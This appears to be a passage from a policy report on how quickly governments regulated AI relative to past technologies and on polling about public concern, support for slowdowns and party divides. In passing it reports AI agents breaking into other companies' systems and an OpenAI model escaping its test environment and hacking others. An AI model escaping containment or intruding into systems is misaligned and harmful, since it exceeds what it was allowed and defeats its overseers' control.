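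Governments look even faster on AI when their response is timed from the first disaster. *Exploring Known Unknowns* notes that governments wrote effective rules for most high-risk industries only after a catastrophe, whereas AI rules multiplied without one.

### Starting from the first warnings

Governments look much slower if we count from published warnings. *Securing the AI Frontier* (2025) traces the debate about intelligent machines and their consequences to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, and finds that decades of discussion about existential risk led to little concrete action. The AI Act entered into force 74 years after Turing's paper.

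Tobacco is a standard example of a slow government response. *Regulation Works* (2026) counts 40 years between the clear scientific finding that smoking was harmful and the American settlement of 1998, in which the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and restrict marketing to minors. By the longest measure of response time, governments were slower to act on AI than on tobacco.

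That comparison is too harsh. By the 1950s smokers were dying, and legislators could have acted on the evidence. But in 1950 nobody could build the machines Turing was writing about, so there was nothing to inspect or license. A later warning is a fairer starting point. The EU's enforcement powers took effect almost nine years after Yudkowsky's "fire alarm" essay of October 2017, and a little over three years after leading AI scientists warned of human extinction in May 2023. Biden signed his order only five months after that 2023 statement. Somebody usually warns about a new technology very early, so the measured delay depends mostly on which warning one thinks governments should have heeded.

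### Ten doublings

Calendar time may be the wrong measure of how quickly governments respond, because how much a three-year delay matters depends on how much the technology changes in that time. Technology Liberation Front (2018) discusses a 2009 book by Larry Downes, who argued that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change only incrementally.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a rough measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a newer set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

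At one doubling every 131 days, the length of task a model can complete would double about ten times, or grow roughly a thousandfold, in the 44 months (1,341 days) from ChatGPT to the EU's enforcement powers. METR's individual results fit this reasonably well. It measured a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview three years later, which is about eight doublings.

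The figure of ten is an estimate. METR's older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which would mean about eight doublings. A chart by Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole period since 2019, which would mean seven. METR also corrected its statistical model in March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explains that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is only about a third of one doubling, and Poleg's chart puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, so the correction doesn't seem to have changed the trend much. A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last few months of the calculation are extrapolation.

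The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, and METR's paper found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter, but they grew at a similar rate, so the number of doublings would hardly change. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that METR gave people a limit of eight hours and timed only those who succeeded, which biases the human side of the comparison. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can handle.

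There is no standard measure of how much a technology changed before governments acted, but flight times allow a crude comparison between aviation and AI. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day in 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In 1927, a year after the Air Commerce Act, Charles Lindbergh flew to Paris in about 33½ hours, which is eleven doublings. By this measure, AI changed about as much as aviation did before governments acted, but in less than four years. The comparison shouldn't be given much weight, because flight times grew fastest in the early years and another measure, such as speed, would give far fewer doublings. Still, it shows how a response that came within a few years can be ordinary relative to how fast the technology was changing.

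How quickly governments update their rules also matters. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott warned in 2009, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, that American lawmaking was slowing down just as technology sped up. They wrote that Congress may not return to a subject for years or decades after passing a law, and that the law can become obsolete before it does. The EU agreed its computing threshold in late 2023, about seven doublings before it could punish anyone for ignoring the attached duties. The paper suggested giving laws expiry dates or compulsory reviews. New York's rule-writing office is another way to keep a law up to date.

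### Who chose the cases?

The historical cases were not chosen at random, so although they are sensible choices for drawing lessons, they are a poor basis for calculating how long governments normally take to act on a new technology. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) lists other authors' choices, which include the space race, in vitro fertilisation, atomic energy and the industrial revolution.

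Comparisons of how quickly governments responded to AI and to earlier technologies could be biased in either direction. A list of technologies and the dates of their first laws leaves out those that never got one, which makes past governments look faster than they were. People also remember scandals such as tobacco better than the many products that an existing agency quietly dealt with, which makes past governments look slower. A proper test would require choosing the technologies before looking at their histories, and using the same kinds of event to mark the start and end of each delay. *Exploring Known Unknowns* found no peer-reviewed study that does this for AI.

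### Should weak rules count?

Critics of the favourable view make a more basic objection, that a government can always act quickly if it doesn't have to do much. Biden's order took 11 months, but it only required companies to report, and it lasted less than 15 months. The order doesn't count if we measure the time to a rule that is still in force and that officials can enforce against the developers of frontier models. By that measure, California took 37 months, until SB 53 took effect, and the EU took 44. The federal government still has no such rule after four years.

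This objection seems right if it is also applied to earlier technologies. The guidelines on recombinant DNA were a condition of funding, Britain's early wiring rules came from a professional society, and the trading halts of 2010 were a trial. Excluding them removes most of the fast cases from the comparison and makes AI's 37 to 44 months look faster. However, if a rule must also have led to a penalty against a frontier developer, neither period measured for AI seems to have ended.

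How quickly governments regulate is also a poor guide to how good their rules are. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) argues against rushing by citing the red flag laws, in which legislators treated a new machine as if it were a more dangerous kind of horse. Aviation rules came late, but *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says they helped improve safety more than a thousandfold.

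On speed alone, Barnett's expectation has proved more accurate than Hobbhahn's story, in which officials passed no foundational law in the 2020s. China, the EU and California all had binding rules within about three years of ChatGPT, and few earlier technologies were regulated sooner on a comparable measure. The US Congress is the main exception, though it has so far taken less time than it took to act on aircraft. The advantage mostly disappears when the lag is counted in doublings rather than years, so governments have acted faster than before but not fast enough to keep up.

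## What does the public want done about AI, and how much does it care?

Barnett expected governments to regulate AI partly because people would object to being killed by it whatever their philosophy. Polls partly support him. Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but far fewer treat it as a main reason to choose one candidate over another. News reports tend to use "public concern" for several things that polls can measure separately: worry, support for a policy, support for that policy after people hear its drawbacks, and salience, or how important people consider the issue compared with others. A high figure for one is weak evidence of a high figure for another.

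### Worry was high from the start

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, 61% of American adults believed that AI could threaten civilisation and 22% disagreed, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 people (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*). When Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters in the six days to 5 October 2026, 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025 (Reuters, carried by CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

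The two polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful, but they show no sign of a large rise. That is a little surprising, because over the same period the best models went from doing tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Many people may have formed their view of AI, perhaps from films, before they had much experience of it.

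Opinion of AI's present effects may be getting worse. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 20 September 2026, 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But a three-point change could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

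How worried people look depends a lot on the question. Reuters asked whether a disaster *could* happen, so its 62% includes both people who expect one and people who consider it a remote possibility. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 American adults how great the danger was in a poll for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It would be fair to report either that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which is almost the same as the Reuters figure, or that 37% saw at least a significant one.

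The figure is much lower when people have to think of AI themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. A 2023 YouGov poll that used a different method found much the same order, so AI's low place was not just a result of the open question.

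| Question about AI and human survival | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | US voters, October 2026 | 62% yes |
| How big is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | US adults, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or higher |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | An earlier YouGov poll | 44% very or somewhat likely |
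| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | US adults, an earlier survey | 22% at least moderately likely |
| What are the three likeliest causes of extinction? (no options offered) | British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI |

The two earlier surveys in the table come from a post by Wilson on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the one with the 50-year limit, 72% of adults also said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Wilson found this surprising, because anyone who gives extinction a moderate chance should presumably worry a lot. Wilson concluded that people had not thought through the implications and that explaining them would help.

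Alternatively, many of these answers may express general unease about AI rather than a forecast. This seems likely for at least some of the 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, since fewer than one in six Americans live as if they believed this.

### Most people want rules and a slower pace

In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters in a poll for the Harvard Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably raised that figure, and an agency answering to the current or next president might well have got less support.

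People are less sure who should be responsible for AI. In the Fox poll, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for it, 51% said the federal government and 39% said state governments. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most people thought companies and government should share responsibility, but doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. These answers are compatible, since a voter can hold a company responsible for the safety of its products and still want somebody else to check them.

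Pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development in three polls within the same eight days in September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were not sure or did not answer. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% did not know. In the CBS poll, most people preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

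Changing "slow" to "pause" lowered support by only seven points but more than doubled opposition, though some of that may come from other differences between the polls. A campaign that relies on the 55% support for a slowdown should expect considerably more resistance if it proposes a pause.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll was also taken after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace on 12 September and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him. In the poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed this news. Supporting a slowdown is fairly easy when the industry's own leaders are asking for one, and nobody knows yet whether support would last if those leaders changed their minds.

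### What happens when a policy has a cost

Polls on AI policy often ask whether people want something attractive without mentioning what they would have to give up for it. A better question asks people to choose between two things they might want. The table shows the main American examples of such questions from 2026, along with the two questions about pace.

| Choice | Poll | First option | Second option |
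|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | Fox, May | 80% | 19% |
| Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 73% | 23% |
| Slowing AI down is a good thing, or a bad thing | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 55% | 13% |
| Pause AI development, or continue | Politico, September | 48% | 31% |
| Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | Fox, May | 51% | 49% |

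Safety leads by at least 50 points in the first two comparisons, but the alternatives are weak. "Promoting innovation" can sound like helping companies make money, and hardly anyone opposes developing a technology responsibly. Gallup asked about a trade-off more directly in 2025, when 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

Most respondents to the CBS poll wanted to slow AI development down, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The poll didn't make them choose between these goals. The goals don't strictly contradict each other, because both countries could slow down while the United States stayed ahead. But a president who rejects a slowdown because of China and a senator who demands one could each cite this poll in support.

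Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that falling behind China was not at the top of most Americans' minds. The 73–23 result supports his claim about Americans' priorities, but the CBS result suggests that many would still listen to an argument about China.

The even split on working with other countries may be the biggest problem for safety policy. A slowdown that does not leave America behind would need China's agreement, so many voters seem to want such a slowdown but not the negotiations that could produce it. The parties also lean in opposite directions on working with other countries, but not on protecting the public.

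None of these questions mentions a personal sacrifice. The polls show that people will trade away national ambitions for safety, but they don't yet show what people would give up themselves. CBS found some optimism that AI would help discover medical treatments, so a pollster could ask whether people would accept waiting several years longer for a new cancer drug.

### Do advocates' polls find more worry?

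Organisations that want stricter rules pay for many AI polls, which is a reason for suspicion. One such organisation, the Seismic Foundation, looks for ways to mobilise people about AI risk. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses this survey and compares it with others.

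They report that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, both in Seismic's survey and in others, which is almost the same as the Reuters/Ipsos figure. Seismic found that 57% were concerned about jobs, while a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 71% of Americans feared AI would permanently put too many people out of work. The comparison is rough, because four of Seismic's five countries are in Europe, but it gives no reason to think the advocates inflated their numbers.

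Advocates' influence seems to show more in how they describe their results. Diffusion, which tests messages about AI and recommends language to politicians, commissioned a YouGov survey with the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on 2,774 British adults and several focus groups, says that the public "overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI" and that its views are increasingly shaping how people vote. Independent pollsters also find this support for regulation almost everywhere, but the claim about voting concerns salience, for which the evidence is much weaker.

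### AI is in the middle of voters' lists

The best recent measure of how much voters care about AI is Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections. Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, and AI came eleventh.

| Issue | Share of voters calling it very important |
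|---|---|
| The economy | 84% |
| The future of democracy | 73% |
| Healthcare | 68% |
| Immigration | 59% |
| Abortion | 46% |
| Gun policy | 45% |
| **Artificial intelligence** | **44%** |
| Size and scope of the federal government | 43% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% |
| Policies on gay, lesbian and transgender people | 23% |

Pew describes AI's ranking as fairly low, though a place next to abortion and guns could also look rather high for a subject that hardly figured in elections four years earlier. Large groups of voters will reject a candidate over abortion or guns, but a question about importance does not show whether any would do so over AI. Supporters of Democratic candidates gave AI more weight than supporters of Republicans did.

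The format also makes every issue on the list look more important. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. When Pew instead asked an open question about what voters most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss, 29% named the economy. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the midterms in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that ethics in government came second with 9%, so AI cannot have had more than that. AI does much better when a pollster suggests it. The same article reports that a September poll by Emerson found AI regulation among the leading factors in voters' decisions, alongside jobs, tariffs, petrol prices, immigration and the war with Iran.

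The Fox and Pew polls together show that more voters want AI regulated than treat it as a major voting issue. In May, 77% of registered voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In the autumn, after a summer of AI incidents, 44% called AI very important to their vote.

AI's place in the middle of Pew's list probably represents a rise, but the surveys' questions differ too much to measure it. Pew compared several issues with 2022 but gave no earlier figure for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which AI's salience was low, and in Seismic's 2025 survey people still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

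Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the scientists' 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They warn that search data are volatile and respond to whatever is in the news. Even so, the stories about teenagers prompted people to look up regulation, which the scientists' warning about human extinction had not done.

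### Extinction is a poor way to get people to act

The same researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which arguments would persuade people. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

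Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk worst or second worst, and even people aged 18 to 24, who liked it most, ranked it fourth of six.

The test has some weaknesses:

- It only ranks messages against each other. A message in last place may still persuade many people.
- With three messages per theme, one bad line can sink the average. This happened to mental health, because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The authors argue that the theme mattered more than the wording.
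- Nobody had to do anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the problem with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to get closer to real behaviour. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had described a "mobilization gap" in which majorities support regulation but there are no mass demonstrations and few people join campaigns. In March 2026, the group ran a trial with 3,467 British adults, using random assignment to test how reading about different AI harms affected their willingness to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

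On the study's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index appears to measure each harm relative to the most effective one, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act against extinction. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

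The two experiments had different results for which messages work best, partly because the American one didn't test any about the environment. Their results match on what works worst, and that finding is fairly convincing because the experiments used different methods in different countries.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, the main obstacle is unfamiliarity, since the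 film affected opinion even though it reminded viewers of death. The public could then react differently to warnings about AI after seeing something go wrong.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. One argument worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised the risk of catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many people this argument would persuade, but a real incident seems to have provided a link between present problems and catastrophe that was missing before.

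The public does respond to some frontier AI risks that are less extreme than extinction. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with the oldest people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another experiment, which compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though that story was invented and the others came from news reports. The same failure to control a model can lead to one person's poisoning or to human extinction, but people find the poisoning much easier to imagine.

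Warnings about extinction also don't seem to crowd out other worries. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. For a campaign, the main drawback of such a message is probably that it takes attention that a better one would have received.

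### Seven countries, two imaginary laws

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person repeatedly chooses between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. The features that appear more often in the chosen proposals are the ones people prefer, so researchers can identify preferences without asking about them directly.

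The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or tech firms set the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large.

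The twelve-point difference includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, safety must have won about 60% of the time. That is still much closer than the 80–19 result in the Fox poll, partly because people were also weighing who would write the rules and where they would apply. The Fox result is probably a better guide to how safety would do as a slogan, and the 60% to how it would do as one feature of a complicated bill.

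The preference for rules that put safety before innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and only modest in India. In China, the difference was too small to rule out chance. When asked simply whether AI requires regulation, people agreed most in China, Britain and the United States, and least in India and South Africa, where agreement was still substantial. Support for regulation was about the same in China as in Britain.

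Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, much as in the Fox poll. The public was therefore least keen on international rules in the two countries whose agreement matters most for frontier AI.

The study covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so "safety" could mean protection from an unfair manager or a mistaken arrest. It included no questions about dangerous capabilities in frontier models. It also used an online panel, and matching a sample to the population by age, gender and education does not make the respondents typical of a country like India in other ways.

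Political ideology made no difference to support for regulation in these seven countries, but an older German survey did find a link with politics. The German government commissioned telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers with a statistical model of how opinions depend on one another. It found that support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on which parties people favoured and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The studies may have reached different results because Lundgren and Tallberg used questions about the economy and the role of government, while the German survey asked how people intended to vote. Someone whose general beliefs favour a law may still dislike it because of who proposed it.

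Support for a pause is similar in several rich countries. Politico's September survey covered 12,407 people in six of them. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report, gives 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. It describes these as the shares worried about uncontrolled AI, but they probably show support for a pause, because the American figure matches the 48% who wanted one. Spain was the least worried, with 39.8% in favour of continuing. American support for a pause is not unusual, even though the US government has passed no law on frontier AI safety and three of the other countries are covered by an EU law.

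### Safety from frontier AI, or rules in general?

Most public demand seems to be for regulation in general. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could threaten humankind. More voters saw AI as a threat to workers than saw foreign competition, large corporations or illegal immigration that way. CBS found that concern about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as one of a wider set of changes that make life more pressured and less stable. This would explain why the same person can object to chatbots for children, lost jobs and runaway models without ranking them.

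The best evidence that the public wants protection from frontier AI is its support for a slowdown or a pause, since those proposals were about the companies building the most powerful models. About half of Americans support one or the other. CBS also found that most people worried about models acting on their own to harm humans, and even more worried about people using models to harm others. Both are frontier AI risks when the harm is large enough. But none of the poll questions discussed here covers the measures in the laws and bills, such as tests for help with biological weapons, independent audits or reports of dangerous incidents. People who want AI regulated would probably support these measures too, though there is little sign that they are asking for them.

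This gives politicians a lot of freedom. A government could set up a bipartisan agency, have it protect children from chatbots and label deepfakes, and satisfy many of the 74% without examining a single frontier model. It could also give the agency power over frontier models, and few voters would object. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when an issue has low salience, officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome. They see this as a danger because the technology industry is well organised. But low salience does not always favour the industry, since the EU's duties for frontier developers and Biden's reporting rule were both introduced when hardly anyone was voting on AI.

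## How far apart are Democratic and Republican voters on AI?

The party gap on AI in recent polls ranges from zero to 30 points, depending on the question. In a June 2026 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger rules, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted mandatory safety tests before AI systems are released (Cawley, 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that October, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

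The table below groups the main results by type of question. A minus sign means more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer. Pew's figures come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst's come from Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives rounded results from AP-NORC, and CNA reported the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. The figures for the campaign group Demand Progress come from Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The rest come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want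 More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

| Type | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Worry | AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
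| Worry | More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Worry | AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Worry | High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Worry | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Rules | Mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
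| Rules | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | Fox, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Rules | Strict regulation | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Rules | More regulation | Navigator, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Rules | Stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Rules | Coordinate with other countries | Fox, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
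| Rules | Limit the building of data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Government | It has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government | It is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Government | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Companies | Trust them to give safety enough priority | Demand Progress, December 2025 | 8% | 18% | −10 |

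The smallest gaps may be due to chance. A poll of 1,000 people includes roughly 400 supporters of each party, and with groups of that size, chance can easily produce a difference of five or six points. The gap in the Fox result on protecting the public is no larger than that.

### Specific safety measures divide voters least

The AIPI survey is one of the few to cover measures like those in the current bills, and Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. A guaranteed "off" switch was supported by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Similarly, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans thought Congress should address loss of control, and 84% and 83% supported not building such systems until people can control them. These questions are the closest to frontier AI risk, so they matter more for safety policy than general attitudes to AI. But Cawley's short descriptions mention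 no drawbacks, and support might fall more in one party than the other if a poll described them.

Gaps tend to be wider when a question involves an issue that divided the parties before ChatGPT. Inequality is the clearest case. Questions about data centres also involve energy and the environment, and questions about coordinating with other countries involve the older dispute over whether the United States should commit to international agreements. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with China, while Democrats were more likely to want to minimise environmental harm. But most people in both parties thought it highly important that the government protect workers and keep AI under human control.

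The word "regulation" probably has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because Republicans have long been warier of regulating business. Eichen and colleagues expected a divide for this reason. They found a 12-point gap and described the parties as "of one mind". When they controlled for race, education, income, age, gender and ideology, party made no significant difference to views on regulating AI. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of the effect of party, and a candidate would still face the full 12-point gap.

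The parties can be on the same side even when the gap between them is large. In the October polls, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted stricter regulation and thought the government was not doing enough, but the Democratic majorities were much larger. The parties took opposite sides on international coordination and on limits for data centres. But when ABC/Post/Ipsos asked about a new data centre in people's own community, 58% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were opposed.

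### Republicans used to be the more worried party

Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI in Pew's June 2025 survey, after moving in opposite directions since 2023. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been the more concerned party since Pew began asking in 2021, when only 31% of Democrats gave that answer. By 2025 the Republican share had fallen to 50% and the Democratic share had risen to 51%.

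Later polls suggest that the partisan divide kept shifting. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, with a ten-point rise among Democrats. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans in early 2026 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. By October, the gap between the parties was 12 points on Navigator's question about anxiety and 16 on whether AI is bad for society. These questions differ too much to form a single series, but Democrats were more negative about AI on all of them, whereas Pew had found Republicans more negative in 2023.

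*Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) found the same reversal with a different question. Since April 2024, the study has asked 11 American adults a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. Democrats were more supportive at first, but Republican support rose faster and overtook Democratic support around the end of 2024.

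Jones guessed at three possible causes: Republicans may have liked the growing commercial use of AI, Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk, or people may expect more from a new technology when their own party is about to take power. In a later version of the paper, from June 2026, he warned that AI "may face a future resembling the politicization of climate science". He also predicted that, over the following year, party, age and sex would together explain more of the variation in support.

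The study's great advantage is that its wording never changes. However, its respondents signed up to take paid surveys online, and 11 a day comes to only about 330 a month across both parties and independents. Its trends also call for caution, because they have changed as more data came in. An early version, with data up to February 2025, reported that Americans increasingly supported AI development, but Jones later dated the end of that rise to April 2025, after which support fell among both men and women. The early version also showed the parties crossing, and later data did not reverse that.

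Democrats are warier of AI than Republicans even though they use it at least as much at work, so inexperience does not explain their wariness. *The Politics of AI*, a study based on Gallup data, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference disappeared after accounting for education, so it mostly reflects what jobs people have.

### Trust depends on who is in power

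The clearest reversal in the table is over trust in government. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

Pew gave no comparable figures from Biden's presidency, so its data cannot prove that the gap depends on who is president. That seems very likely, though, because Democrats want more regulation than Republicans do and would otherwise have little reason to trust the regulator less. More recently, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that most Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. In the Annenberg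 Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 32% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive effect on the government's effectiveness. Part of that 15-point difference may come from Republicans being more positive about AI generally, since they were also nine points more positive about its effect on the creative arts.

A Democrat who says the government has done too little may want stricter rules, or may be expressing disapproval of Trump. This could explain why the partisan gap is about 25 points on the "too little" questions, but between 12 and 19 points on wanting more or stricter regulation.

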